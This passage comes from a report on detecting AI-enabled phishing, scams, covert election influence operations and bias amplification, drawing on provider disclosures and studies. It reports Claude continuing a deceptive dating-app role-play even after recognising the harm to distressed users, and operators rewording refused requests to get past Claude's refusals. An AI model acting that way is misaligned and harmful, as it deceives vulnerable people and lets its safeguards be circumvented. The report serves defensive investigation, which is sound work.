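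The group's main way into accounts was device code phishing. Some services legitimately let people sign in on one device by entering a code on another, and the attacker tricks the victim into entering a code that approves the attacker's device. The victim does this on the real sign-in page, so checking the web address does not help. The traces left in the account are a newly approved device and, in some cases, a later bulk export of email. The group used this method in a token theft campaign that gave it access to mail records from at least eight organisations.

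Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026) describes phishing that targets two other legitimate routes into an account, app passwords and OAuth. An app password is a separate password that lets a particular program sign in, while OAuth lets a user allow one service to access an account on another. An employer can set up alerts for new devices, app passwords and permissions, though an employee with a new phone would trigger them too.

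Someone has to act on such an alert quickly. Anthropic describes criminals who went from a stolen developer token, a code that works like a password, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. According to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity’*, Google found that attackers had used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials, all in under six hours. In both cases, a security team that waited until morning to read its overnight alerts could have been too late.

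The newest pattern in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, is a move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that two months earlier, Google had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, and people were still directing the agents. As agents take over more of the work, the pauses between stages of an attack are likely to shrink, leaving less time to use a trace from one stage to prevent the next.

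### How often people click

Two field trials compared AI-written spear phishing (phishing tailored to an individual) with emails written by people. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups. Czybik and colleagues sent their emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. The table gives the share of people who clicked the link.

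| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% | About 4% |
| Personal, written by AI | 54% | 10% |
| Personal, written by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |
| Personal, written by people | 54% | 24% |

The two trials' results probably differ so much because of who took part. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, and had provided their affiliation and field of work. The university's employees had regular training and received a warning a week before the phishing began. The smaller trial is also too imprecise to establish that AI matches human experts. If its groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, so a 54% click rate could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 70%. In the larger trial, AI did not match human experts.

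Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but part of that difference comes from who received which email. Every personal email went to someone with information on the web, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among employees with such information, about 6% clicked on a generic email, and the click rate for personal emails was less than twice that. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 600 people who received generic emails.

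About 12% of employees with little or moderate public information online clicked on the personalized AI emails, compared with 6% of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles, so the emails lost the details that made them personal. This may explain the lower click rate, and a survey supports the explanation. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages with four levels of personal detail, and participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. The most detailed messages scored 7.6 points higher than the least detailed on a 100-point scale of how convincing they were, which suggests that personal detail makes messages modestly more persuasive.

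For detecting phishing, the money and time needed to produce these emails matter as much as the click rate. An AI-written email cost about three cents, while the human author spent seven minutes on each. At the trial's rates, 1,000 AI-written emails would bring about 100 clicks for $30. A person could get about 240 clicks from the same number of targets but would need almost 120 hours. At three cents an email, an attacker can send thousands of people different messages, which a filter that looks for the same text in many inboxes will not catch.

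### Evidence in the inbox

Czybik and colleagues tested their 3,949 emails against the university's commercial filters, which flagged one. (For the trial, the university let all the emails through.) The text varied from person to person, but the system reused a set of invented senders, and the researchers point out that the senders' names could have been a reliable signal for blocking. A filter can learn such a pattern only after some messages have arrived, so the first recipients would have had no protection. But the emails went out over two weeks, so there would have been time to protect many of the others.

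A domain's age and whether it belongs to the organisation named in the message are also useful clues. Standard authentication checks can confirm that an email came from the domain it names, but emails from a domain the attacker owns will pass them.

Investigators can check some of the best evidence against the outside world, so better writing would not hide it. OpenAI found scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as American law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. The firms had incongruous web domains and street addresses that did not seem to exist, and OpenAI found no evidence that any state had licensed them. They directed clients to messaging apps, and some "attorneys" worked for several supposed firms at once.

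The wording of an email is becoming a less informative sign of phishing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared the vocabulary of phishing and legitimate emails, giving more weight to distinctive words, and found that AI-written phishing was closer to legitimate email than older phishing was. Google, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*, has observed attackers using models to imitate a target organisation's professional tone or the local language.

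AI models can also check incoming email for phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails and report 97.25% accuracy with no false alarms. But a test this small cannot rule out a troublesome number of false alarms. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the true false alarm rate could be as high as eight in every 1,000 legitimate emails. Heiding and colleagues also found that models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its intention.

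*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) found large differences between models and between languages. In English, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 89% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate ones, while Grok-3 caught every phishing email but wrongly flagged 24% of legitimate ones. In Bangla, Claude's false alarm rate rose to 31%. The published percentages fit a test set of nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, which would make Claude's 89% eight out of nine. The false alarm rates are therefore more reliable than the detection rates. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, a false alarm rate of 2.4% produces about 24 false alarms for each phishing email.

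Realistic AI-generated phishing emails for testing detectors are hard to obtain. For *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), researchers generated about 300 phishing emails with ChatGPT and Llama, but the models' safeguards made many of them unconvincing, and only 88 were good enough to use. A detector that does well on those 88 could do worse against an attacker who has time to rewrite and a model without safeguards.

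Other detectors look for signs that a machine wrote the text. Heiding and colleagues cite a style-based detector that reached 96% accuracy on AI-written phishing. But writers can change their style once they know what gives them away. In 2025, people online discussed frequent long dashes as a possible sign of AI writing. OpenAI then found that a scam network, probably in Cambodia, had told ChatGPT to leave out the dashes or had apparently removed them by hand. OpenAI could see the instruction, but it is weak evidence of fraud, because many students and office workers also do not want their writing to look machine-made.

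Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would provide little evidence of malice. Suppose AI helps write 30% of legitimate emails and 80% of phishing emails, and one email in 1,000 is phishing. Learning that AI helped write an email would raise the chance that it is phishing from 0.1% to less than 0.3%. The detector would also miss phishing written by people, which was the most effective kind in the university trial.

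### Scams that build up over a conversation

A phishing email may need only one mistake from its victim, but many other frauds depend on a relationship. OpenAI divides them into three stages, the "ping" (first contact), the "zing" (stirring up excitement, affection or fear) and the "sting" (taking the money). The largest loss often comes last, so there can be more time to intervene than in phishing. In the Cambodian romance scam, targets paid rising prices for a series of "missions" before the scammers tried to extract a large final sum. OpenAI could not verify how much the scam took. A bank could have noticed the rising payments. An advertising platform could have acted even earlier, because the scammers used paid advertisements to reach Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI believes these advertisements were a key reason the scam reached people.

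ChatGPT's records were revealing partly because the scammers used it for office work. They asked for daily reports listing each victim and an estimate of how much money they could still take from them. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Staff at another scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, and some asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

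In a separate investment scam, targets who joined a WhatsApp group saw what looked like about half a dozen independent investors discussing their trades. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block, so OpenAI could see the full script in one request.

A dating-app fraud described in Anthropic's September 2026 report was much harder to recognise from conversations. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more with in-app coins. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid them to handle video calls and other things Claude could not do, and this made the apps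 seem authentic.

No single exchange revealed the deception. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, where users know they are talking to a machine and the characters are meant to stay in role. The fraud was in what the studio had told its users and how it charged them, and neither was visible in the chats. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude did recognise the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but it continued in character.

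Other companies held different parts of the evidence. Apple and Google could examine the apps, though the studio had designed them to behave differently during store reviews and had varied their code to hide the similarities between them. Payment companies handled the purchases, and other AI providers' models edited profile pictures and suggested replies for the paid workers. The studio's own software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and the other AI companies, but by then at least 25,000 people had talked to the invented profiles.

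## Traces left by AI-driven disinformation in election campaigns

A covert political campaign may never ask its audience for anything, whereas a scammer eventually has to ask for money or a password. Many of the campaign's posts would be unremarkable if their supposed writers existed. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred fake social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and all push the same political view for a week, although nobody behind them holds it. No single post would reveal this, so investigators look for supposedly independent accounts that behave alike.

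*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a group of accounts acting together with the intent to deceive other users. Such groups try to hide their connections, so a list of who follows whom may not expose them.

### Finding accounts that act together

In the usual method, an analyst records what each account posts and when, scores how alike each pair of accounts is, compares the scores with what chance would produce, keeps the pairs whose similarity chance cannot easily explain, and inspects the groups those pairs form.

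Suppose 100 news links are circulating in the last week of a campaign, and an analyst records which ones each of five accounts shares. Accounts A, B and C share 10 links each, while D and E share 80 each. A common similarity score for a pair divides the number of links both accounts shared by the square root of the product of their two totals. A and B have 8 links in common, so their score is 8/√(10 × 10), or 0.8. D and E have 64 in common, so their score is 64/√(80 × 80), which is also 0.8.

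The two pairs differ in how many links they would share by chance, although they look equally suspicious at first. If each account picked its links at random from the 100, A and B, with 10 links each, would share one on average, and D and E would share 64.

| Pair | Links in common | Similarity | Expected by chance | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.80 | 1 | About 1 in 100 million |
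| A and C, B and C | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | About 1 in a million |
| D and E | 64 | 0.80 | 64 | About 61% |
| Any of A, B, C with D or E | 8 | 0.28 | 8 | About 68% |

If the analyst keeps only pairs with a probability below one in 1,000, three pairs remain, and they join A, B and C into a cluster. The calculation assumes that people choose links independently and at random, but people with a common interest don't. Three teachers who get their links from the same union newsletter could therefore produce the same table as three accounts run by a single operator. To tell these cases apart, the analyst reads the cluster's posts and profiles. If the accounts opened on the same day and share each link within seconds of one another, they probably have a single operator.

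Real investigations also involve many more pairs. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a cutoff of one in 1,000 would flag about 50,000 of them by chance. Analysts can set a stricter cutoff or look for several kinds of similarity at once.

Finding coordinated accounts also depends on which features are compared. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a cluster of 16 accounts that promoted one candidate by posting identical content within five minutes of one another. The researchers found the cluster because all 16 pointed to the same website. The accounts used no hashtags, possibly to avoid TikTok's moderation, so comparing hashtags would have missed them.

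### Accuracy, and errors on genuine groups

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller version of this method on nine sets of Twitter data in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. Each set mixed accounts that Twitter had attributed to an information operation with control accounts that had posted on related topics and dates. The method compares accounts' reposts, hashtags and links, and gives more weight to rare items. To estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance, it draws 100,000 random pairs with the same levels of activity.

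This correction made a large difference in the Cuban data, where two pairs of accounts each had a similarity score of about 0.74. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The method then multiplies the probabilities across the three kinds of behaviour and across all of an account's partners, and ranks the accounts by the product. The product is useful only for ranking, because the pieces of evidence are not independent.

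The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, which means it ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account about three times in four. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC varied widely between operations, from almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one to 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, where the method usually ranked the control account as more suspicious.

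The test was easier than real monitoring in two ways. The method can score only accounts with enough activity, and about half of the operation accounts had too little. Operation accounts also made up about half of the accounts it could score, a far larger share than in an ordinary political conversation. With an AUC of 0.75, an analyst could catch roughly 60% of operation accounts while wrongly flagging roughly 25% of the rest. If 100 of 10,000 accounts belonged to an operation, the analyst would flag 60 of them along with 2,475 genuine accounts. The ranking can help investigators decide where to look first, but it is not enough on its own to justify removing accounts.

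Silva and colleagues used individual accounts that discussed similar topics as controls, so they did not measure errors on real grassroots campaigns, where errors could do the most damage. A union or a protest movement would probably be harder to tell from an operation because its members do act together. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their chance model ignores topics and communities, so a high score may reflect shared interests. Online fandoms also coordinate, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out, usually without harming anyone. The same paper cites findings of little or no correlation between coordinated and automated accounts, so checking for automation does not solve the problem.

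*TeleTwin* (2026) sets out a way to measure how often disinformation detectors wrongly flag genuine channels on the messaging service Telegram. It adds invented disinformation channels to a collection of up to 195 genuine ones and sets each detector to catch 80% of the invented channels. It then calculates the share of genuine channels on each political side that the detector flags. A detector that flags one side's genuine channels more often has partly learned to recognise opinions. The paper also checks whether detectors flag genuine channels that merely restated a campaign's message and whose owners may have believed it.

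### Three operations and how Anthropic found them

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. Three of them were discovered in quite different ways, only one of which resembles the method above.

The first was the network of about 70 fake local news sites that published near-identical articles within three minutes. Genuine newspapers often publish the same agency story almost at once, so the timing alone would not be proof. But they normally credit the agency, whereas these sites credited invented reporters and adjusted the tone for each region's readers. Shared hosting then let investigators connect the sites. Anthropic says it identified the operator's account through its ongoing investigations of influence operations in the region, so the burst of articles was one clue in work already under way.

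The network was traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. It published in about 20 languages and sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, apparently according to who was paying. A search for accounts that share an opinion could therefore have missed the connection between them. Another clue was in Anthropic's request log, where the network's prompts always specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Despite the three-minute signal, at least eleven weeks passed between the articles' appearance on 11 September 2025 and the ban, since the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards.

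The second operation was a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic found it through internal detections and traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company had used Claude to build software that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. It also profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies using census data and millions of voter records.

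X would have had to infer the deception from the accounts' behaviour, which the software was designed to disguise. The software made each account look active for a while before using it and regularly changed its network address. Anthropic, the AI provider, could by contrast see the operator building a control panel with a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The request does not show who ordered or paid for the views, and Anthropic could not verify the view counts shown on the operator's panel.

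Even this customer had a cover story, since the company presented its product as a defence against disinformation. Claude refused some requests, including one for a document it identified as political defamation, and the operator then used milder wording to keep building the same thing. When a user rewords a refused request to get the same capability, the sequence is stronger evidence of intent than either request alone.

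The investigative groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about the third operation, which neither of these approaches exposed. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist. It supported the government and attacked France and the domestic opposition. The two groups' reporting also helped Anthropic confirm who was involved. All Eyes on Wagner had shown that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017.

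A coordination detector has almost nothing to compare when a single account writes for a single station. Once Anthropic knew where to look, it found conversations in which the user told Claude to insert pro-Russian talking points, drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored staff articles against political criteria to decide whom to dismiss. When the user asked Claude to name real people as militants to draw security forces' attention to them, Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources. Anthropic has since built automatic detections from this behaviour, so a tip about one operation may help catch others without a tip.

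### False fronts and real newsrooms

The operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 needed fake crowds even less. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark", from Russia, and "Bogus Bylines", from Iran. Both used front identities to get material from real people and publications.

Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its operators recruited local researchers, who apparently did the research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the researchers' own work, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). A detector of AI-written text would therefore have found little to flag, and anyone comparing the accounts would have found real people with real histories.

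The operators exposed themselves through their office work, as the Cambodian romance scammers had. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that this shortcut in writing reports helped get them caught (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, NPR, 2026). If they had written the reports themselves, they would have left much less for OpenAI to find.

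Those reports need checking because the operators who wrote them were trying to impress their bosses. One described a fake email, supposedly from an education authority in Lima, that told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, and a Polish report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The press coverage supports part of the operators' story, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with.

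Bogus Bylines pitched articles to editors under seven invented names. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The articles were mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and partly about American politics. An editor could have caught the deception by speaking to the supposed author or checking whether that person had a past career.

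Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that two of these cases involve the same Russian organisation. Anthropic linked the radio operator in Bangui to Politology, a Wagner influence branch now thought to be under Russian foreign intelligence. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI also saw signs of a connection between Dark Clark and Politology but did not make a firm attribution.

### The Breakout Scale

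Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's content has spread beyond where its operators put it. The table shows the evidence behind some of their ratings.

| Category | Evidence of spread | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with 150 to 350 views and no likes on a typical post | Iranian accounts posing as Latinos |
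| 2 | Several platforms or sites, with no sign that real communities took up the content | The fake newsrooms, the Malaysian platform and Bogus Bylines' social media comments |
| 3 | Apparent "information partnerships" | Newstop Africa, in OpenAI's first assessment |
| 4 | Radio broadcasts or articles in established outlets | The Bangui operation and Bogus Bylines' articles |
| 5 | A public response from a politician | Dark Clark |
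| 6 | A change of policy or other concrete action, such as violence | None of these operations |

Most ratings have been low. None of the first five operations that OpenAI disclosed was rated above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Dark Clark is the first of OpenAI's 30 cases to reach Category 5. Volume seems to matter little, since the fake newsrooms published 8,913 articles and were still rated Category 2, while Dark Clark's rating depends largely on the reaction to one forged email. The low ratings are good evidence that producing a lot of cheap text is not enough to attract an audience.

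OpenAI noticed that operations that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If it measured reach with the Breakout Scale, this pattern partly results from the scale's definition, which puts an operation in a higher category when it gets into established media. The pattern still suggests that editors and broadcasters can prevent more of the spread than platforms can by removing more accounts that nobody reads.

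The ratings also depend on judgement. OpenAI's original Category 3 rating for Newstop Africa relied largely on the apparent partnerships. When OpenAI returned to the operation in 2025, it found that the main X account had 172 followers and that the account's most successful post had four reposts. An analyst who counted views would have been more worried than one who looked for onward sharing, because the operation's YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them.

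A low category is better evidence of limited spread than of limited harm, because the scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. The Malaysian operators fabricated dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil society groups, and such a document could damage its targets even if only a few influential people believed it. A rating can also be low partly because the operation was detected and banned early. OpenAI argues that a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres mattered even though it did not appear to shift opinion, because it showed which messages the operators were testing.

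The companies can rate only the operations they catch. An operation that uses AI sparingly, or runs a model on its own computers, may spread widely without being caught. A high rating also does not mean that AI caused the spread. OpenAI considered both of its October cases similar to the complex operations of earlier years, with AI making some of the work easier.

### Open campaigning and honest mistakes

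Political groups often use AI without hiding who they are. Campaigns use it to make advertisements, and groups on the American left and right now study how chatbots answer voters' questions about candidates. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks those answers and recommends ways to influence them, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Voters may dislike such efforts, but a campaign that makes them openly is not running a covert operation.

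A campaign that openly identifies itself can still deceive people about what happened. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes an AI-generated advertisement that depicted the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Even if the advertisement named its sponsor on screen, a viewer could mistake the scene for real footage. An analyst therefore has to check the sponsor's identity and the truth of the content separately.

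People also spread falsehoods that they believe. The researchers at the Social Research Center worked for a covert operation without intending to deceive anyone, and a voter who reposts a fake news article may believe it. Chatbots can also repeat propaganda without being asked to. In a network diagram, people who unwittingly share an operation's material may appear right next to its operators. The operators are more likely to have used false identities, hidden their location or received instructions, so investigators look for evidence of these before calling an account part of the operation.

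A provider occasionally has direct evidence of what a user knew. Anthropic reports a case tied to Russian state media in which Claude had marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. A reader of the finished article could not tell whether the user was dishonest or careless, but the instruction makes an honest mistake very unlikely.

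### Evidence from elections in 2025 and 2026

One of the clearest cases of AI-assisted work aimed at a particular vote involved Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to turn local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Before the election, the same person helped spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. Several Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated the material, so readers looking for confirmation would have found it in what seemed to be separate sources.

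Anthropic found one of the resulting Telegram posts, which had about 2,000 views, but could not determine how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude. Its bans also came too late for this election, because the disruptions in its report began in December. In Kenya, Anthropic found a pro-government operator preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 general election, which left months to warn others.

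The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 involved far more visible AI. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua reports that the project considers its count almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect, and that much of the material did not disclose its use. Better tracking could explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it, because the rise was more than two thousandfold. The figures do not measure how much of the advertising was deceptive.

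Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) also reported covert activity. It said in October that fake celebrities were urging people not to vote for Democrats and that American intelligence held Russia responsible. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes had told Politico of a Russian campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. They sit on intelligence committees and have access to evidence that outsiders lack, but both are Democrats, so confirmation from someone outside the party would make the attribution more convincing. One weakness of celebrity deepfakes is that the real person can deny them within hours.

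*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes reduced contact between the federal government and its partners in the states and in industry. This can delay warnings even if every detector works, because a state election office may not learn what a provider or an intelligence agency has already found.

These accounts of the midterms all date from before polling day. They record what was circulating and, in some cases, who was thought to be behind it, but they cannot show whether any of it changed votes. That would require comparing people who saw the material with similar people who did not, which is difficult because operators choose their audiences partly by their existing political leanings.

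### Content labels and watermarks

A content label is a visible notice, or a signed record attached to the file, stating that AI made or altered an item. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output and that a matching detector can find. Both can help a voter who would otherwise mistake a synthetic scene for real footage, as with the El-Sayed advertisement.

Watermarks and attached records of a file's origin work best when people have no reason to remove them. A screenshot can omit the attached record, and someone who runs a generator on their own computer may be able to switch off its watermark. Anthropic found operators removing metadata and asking Claude to strip out the usual marks of automated writing. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee quoted by Xinhua, describes a similar tactic against content moderation, in which a propagandist keeps slightly changing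 a post until some versions get through.

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an item is authentic, and asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to check. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports on tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves. A dedicated watermark detector might do better, but only on output from generators that use the watermark it detects.

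Even perfect labels would show only whether AI generated the content. They would mark a candidate's openly sponsored AI advertisement and a foreign deepfake the same way, and would not mark the reports that Dark Clark's unwitting researchers wrote themselves. To tell these apart, an analyst has to find out who published each item and whether they hid their identity.

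## How bias amplification builds up and how monitoring detects it

An AI system can treat one group of people worse than another without an operator directing it, unlike phishing or a covert political campaign. The organisation that uses the system may not know that anything is wrong. Investigators can look for evidence in the totals of the system's ordinary decisions.

Bias amplification occurs when a system's output shows a larger disparity between groups than the data or decisions it learned from. A system that only reproduces the existing disparity does not amplify it. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the extra disparity comes from the algorithm, so it cannot be attributed to the data alone.

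### Measuring a disparity

The simplest form of the standard measure, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use, subtracts one gap from another:

bias amplification = gap in the system's output − gap in the data it learned from

Suppose the hiring tool from the first section learned from recruiters who had selected 30% of men and 28% of women, a gap of two points. In January the tool selects 30% of men and 29% of women. The gap is now one point, so the measure is −1, and the tool has slightly reduced the recruiters' disparity. In June it selects 30% and 24%, a gap of six points, so the measure is +4. A measure of zero would mean only that the tool had kept the recruiters' disparity, and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) warns against reading it as a sign of fairness.

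Two other common measures do not require the training data. The selection-rate ratio divides one group's selection rate by the other's. Under the four-fifths rule, an American employment guideline, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The error-rate gap is the difference in how often the system is wrong about each group. For example, if it rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women, the gap is 10 percentage points.

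| Measure | January | June | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias amplification | −1 point | +4 points | Selection rates, and the gap in the training data |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.97 | 0.80 | Selection rates |
| Gap in error rates | Unknown | Unknown | Who was really qualified |

These measures can disagree. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. Borrowers in the lowest income quarter had defaulted 1.44 times as often as those in the highest, and the model predicted default for them 2.78 times as often, so by the ratio it amplified the disparity. But about 20% of all borrowers had defaulted, while the model predicted default for fewer than 4% in any income group. Its largest gap between income groups was only 2.4 percentage points, compared with roughly seven in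 the data, so by the difference it seems to have reduced the disparity. Narla then applied a standard fairness correction, which brought the ratio to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. The ratio improved even though the model treated every income group much more harshly.

Error rates can also fail to show whether a model has strengthened or weakened a pattern in its data. Wang and Russakovsky imagine a model that labels whether the person in a photograph is painting. In their data, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. Suppose the model is right about every man. If it labels 65% of the women as painting, it has weakened the link between women and painting, and if it labels 85%, it has strengthened it. In either case it could be wrong about ten women in 100, so comparing its accuracy on men and women would give the same result.

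The subtraction measure has its own weakness because it uses the training data as the standard to match. A model that predicts past decisions perfectly scores zero, even if those decisions were discriminatory. Wang and Russakovsky therefore consider other measures better suited to judging whether a system distributes resources fairly.

### Why no single decision reveals it

In June the tool rejects 76 of every 100 women, six more than it would at the men's rate of 70. The files don't show which six rejections are excess, because nearly every rejected applicant has some weakness that could explain the result.

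Wang, Wu and colleagues trained models to mark short written answers from school science tests in California, then compared the results with human marks for students still learning English and for everyone else. On all five questions, the models widened the existing gap in top marks between the two groups by 3.4% to 9.0%, with an average increase of 1.2 percentage points. The models also gave the wrong mark to between 6% and 11% of all answers, so a teacher who found one English learner's good answer marked down could reasonably have taken it for an ordinary error.

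The model amplified the bias because training reduces the average error over all examples, and top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of them. A model could make large errors on those answers while barely raising its average error. It learned what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent writers, and probably came to associate some of their phrasing with knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained on only 1% of the available training answers to imitate a small school dataset, so a model with more examples might amplify the bias less.

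Small totals can also mislead. If an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants and the tool treats them identically, a gap of at least six percentage points in either direction will still occur by chance about a third of the time. With 1,000 of each, it will occur about once in 400 times. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds therefore raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes a test that adapts to group size and identifies groups too small to support any conclusion.

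Very small groups can greatly inflate a measured gap in error rates. In one of Narla's results, a model trained on American criminal records had a gap of 1.00, the largest possible, between the best and worst treated racial groups. The test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Without the groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap was 0.30.

### How a small lean grows

Amplification becomes more serious when a system is retrained on its own output. Suppose women make up 45% of the people a tool selects, and the employer regularly retrains the tool on its selections. Each retraining exaggerates any lean in the data by raising the odds to the power 1.2. The odds are the women's share divided by the men's, 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. After one round, they fall to about 0.79, which corresponds to a women's share of 44%.

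| Rounds of retraining | Women's share of those selected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 15 | 4% |

The exponent is invented for illustration. In this example, the first round moves the share by one point, and even the tenth moves it by only about four, from 26% to 22%. An analyst who compares each version with its latest training data will record a series of small amplifications, because the training data have been shifting too. To see the loss of 23 points over ten rounds, the analyst has to compare the latest share with the share before the first retraining, so the employer needs to keep that original figure.

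The loop would also work the same way if men started in the minority. A group that starts at 55% gains share as fast as the other loses it, while an exact 50% split stays unchanged. Small chance differences at the start can therefore determine which group loses share.

### Evidence on feedback loops

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can eventually send nearly every patrol to one area. In their model, one officer patrols two areas. An urn contains red and black balls, one colour for each area, and each day a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The system records nothing about the area not visited.

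If crime is equally common in both areas, the long-run division of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and collecting more data does not correct it to an equal split. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer is. The quieter area should get about 48% of patrols, in proportion to its crime. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 46% if reports and the officer's own discoveries carry equal weight, but 38% if reports carry only a tenth of the weight. The mathematical model has only two areas and one officer, so it shows how a loop can work but not how large the effect is in any city.

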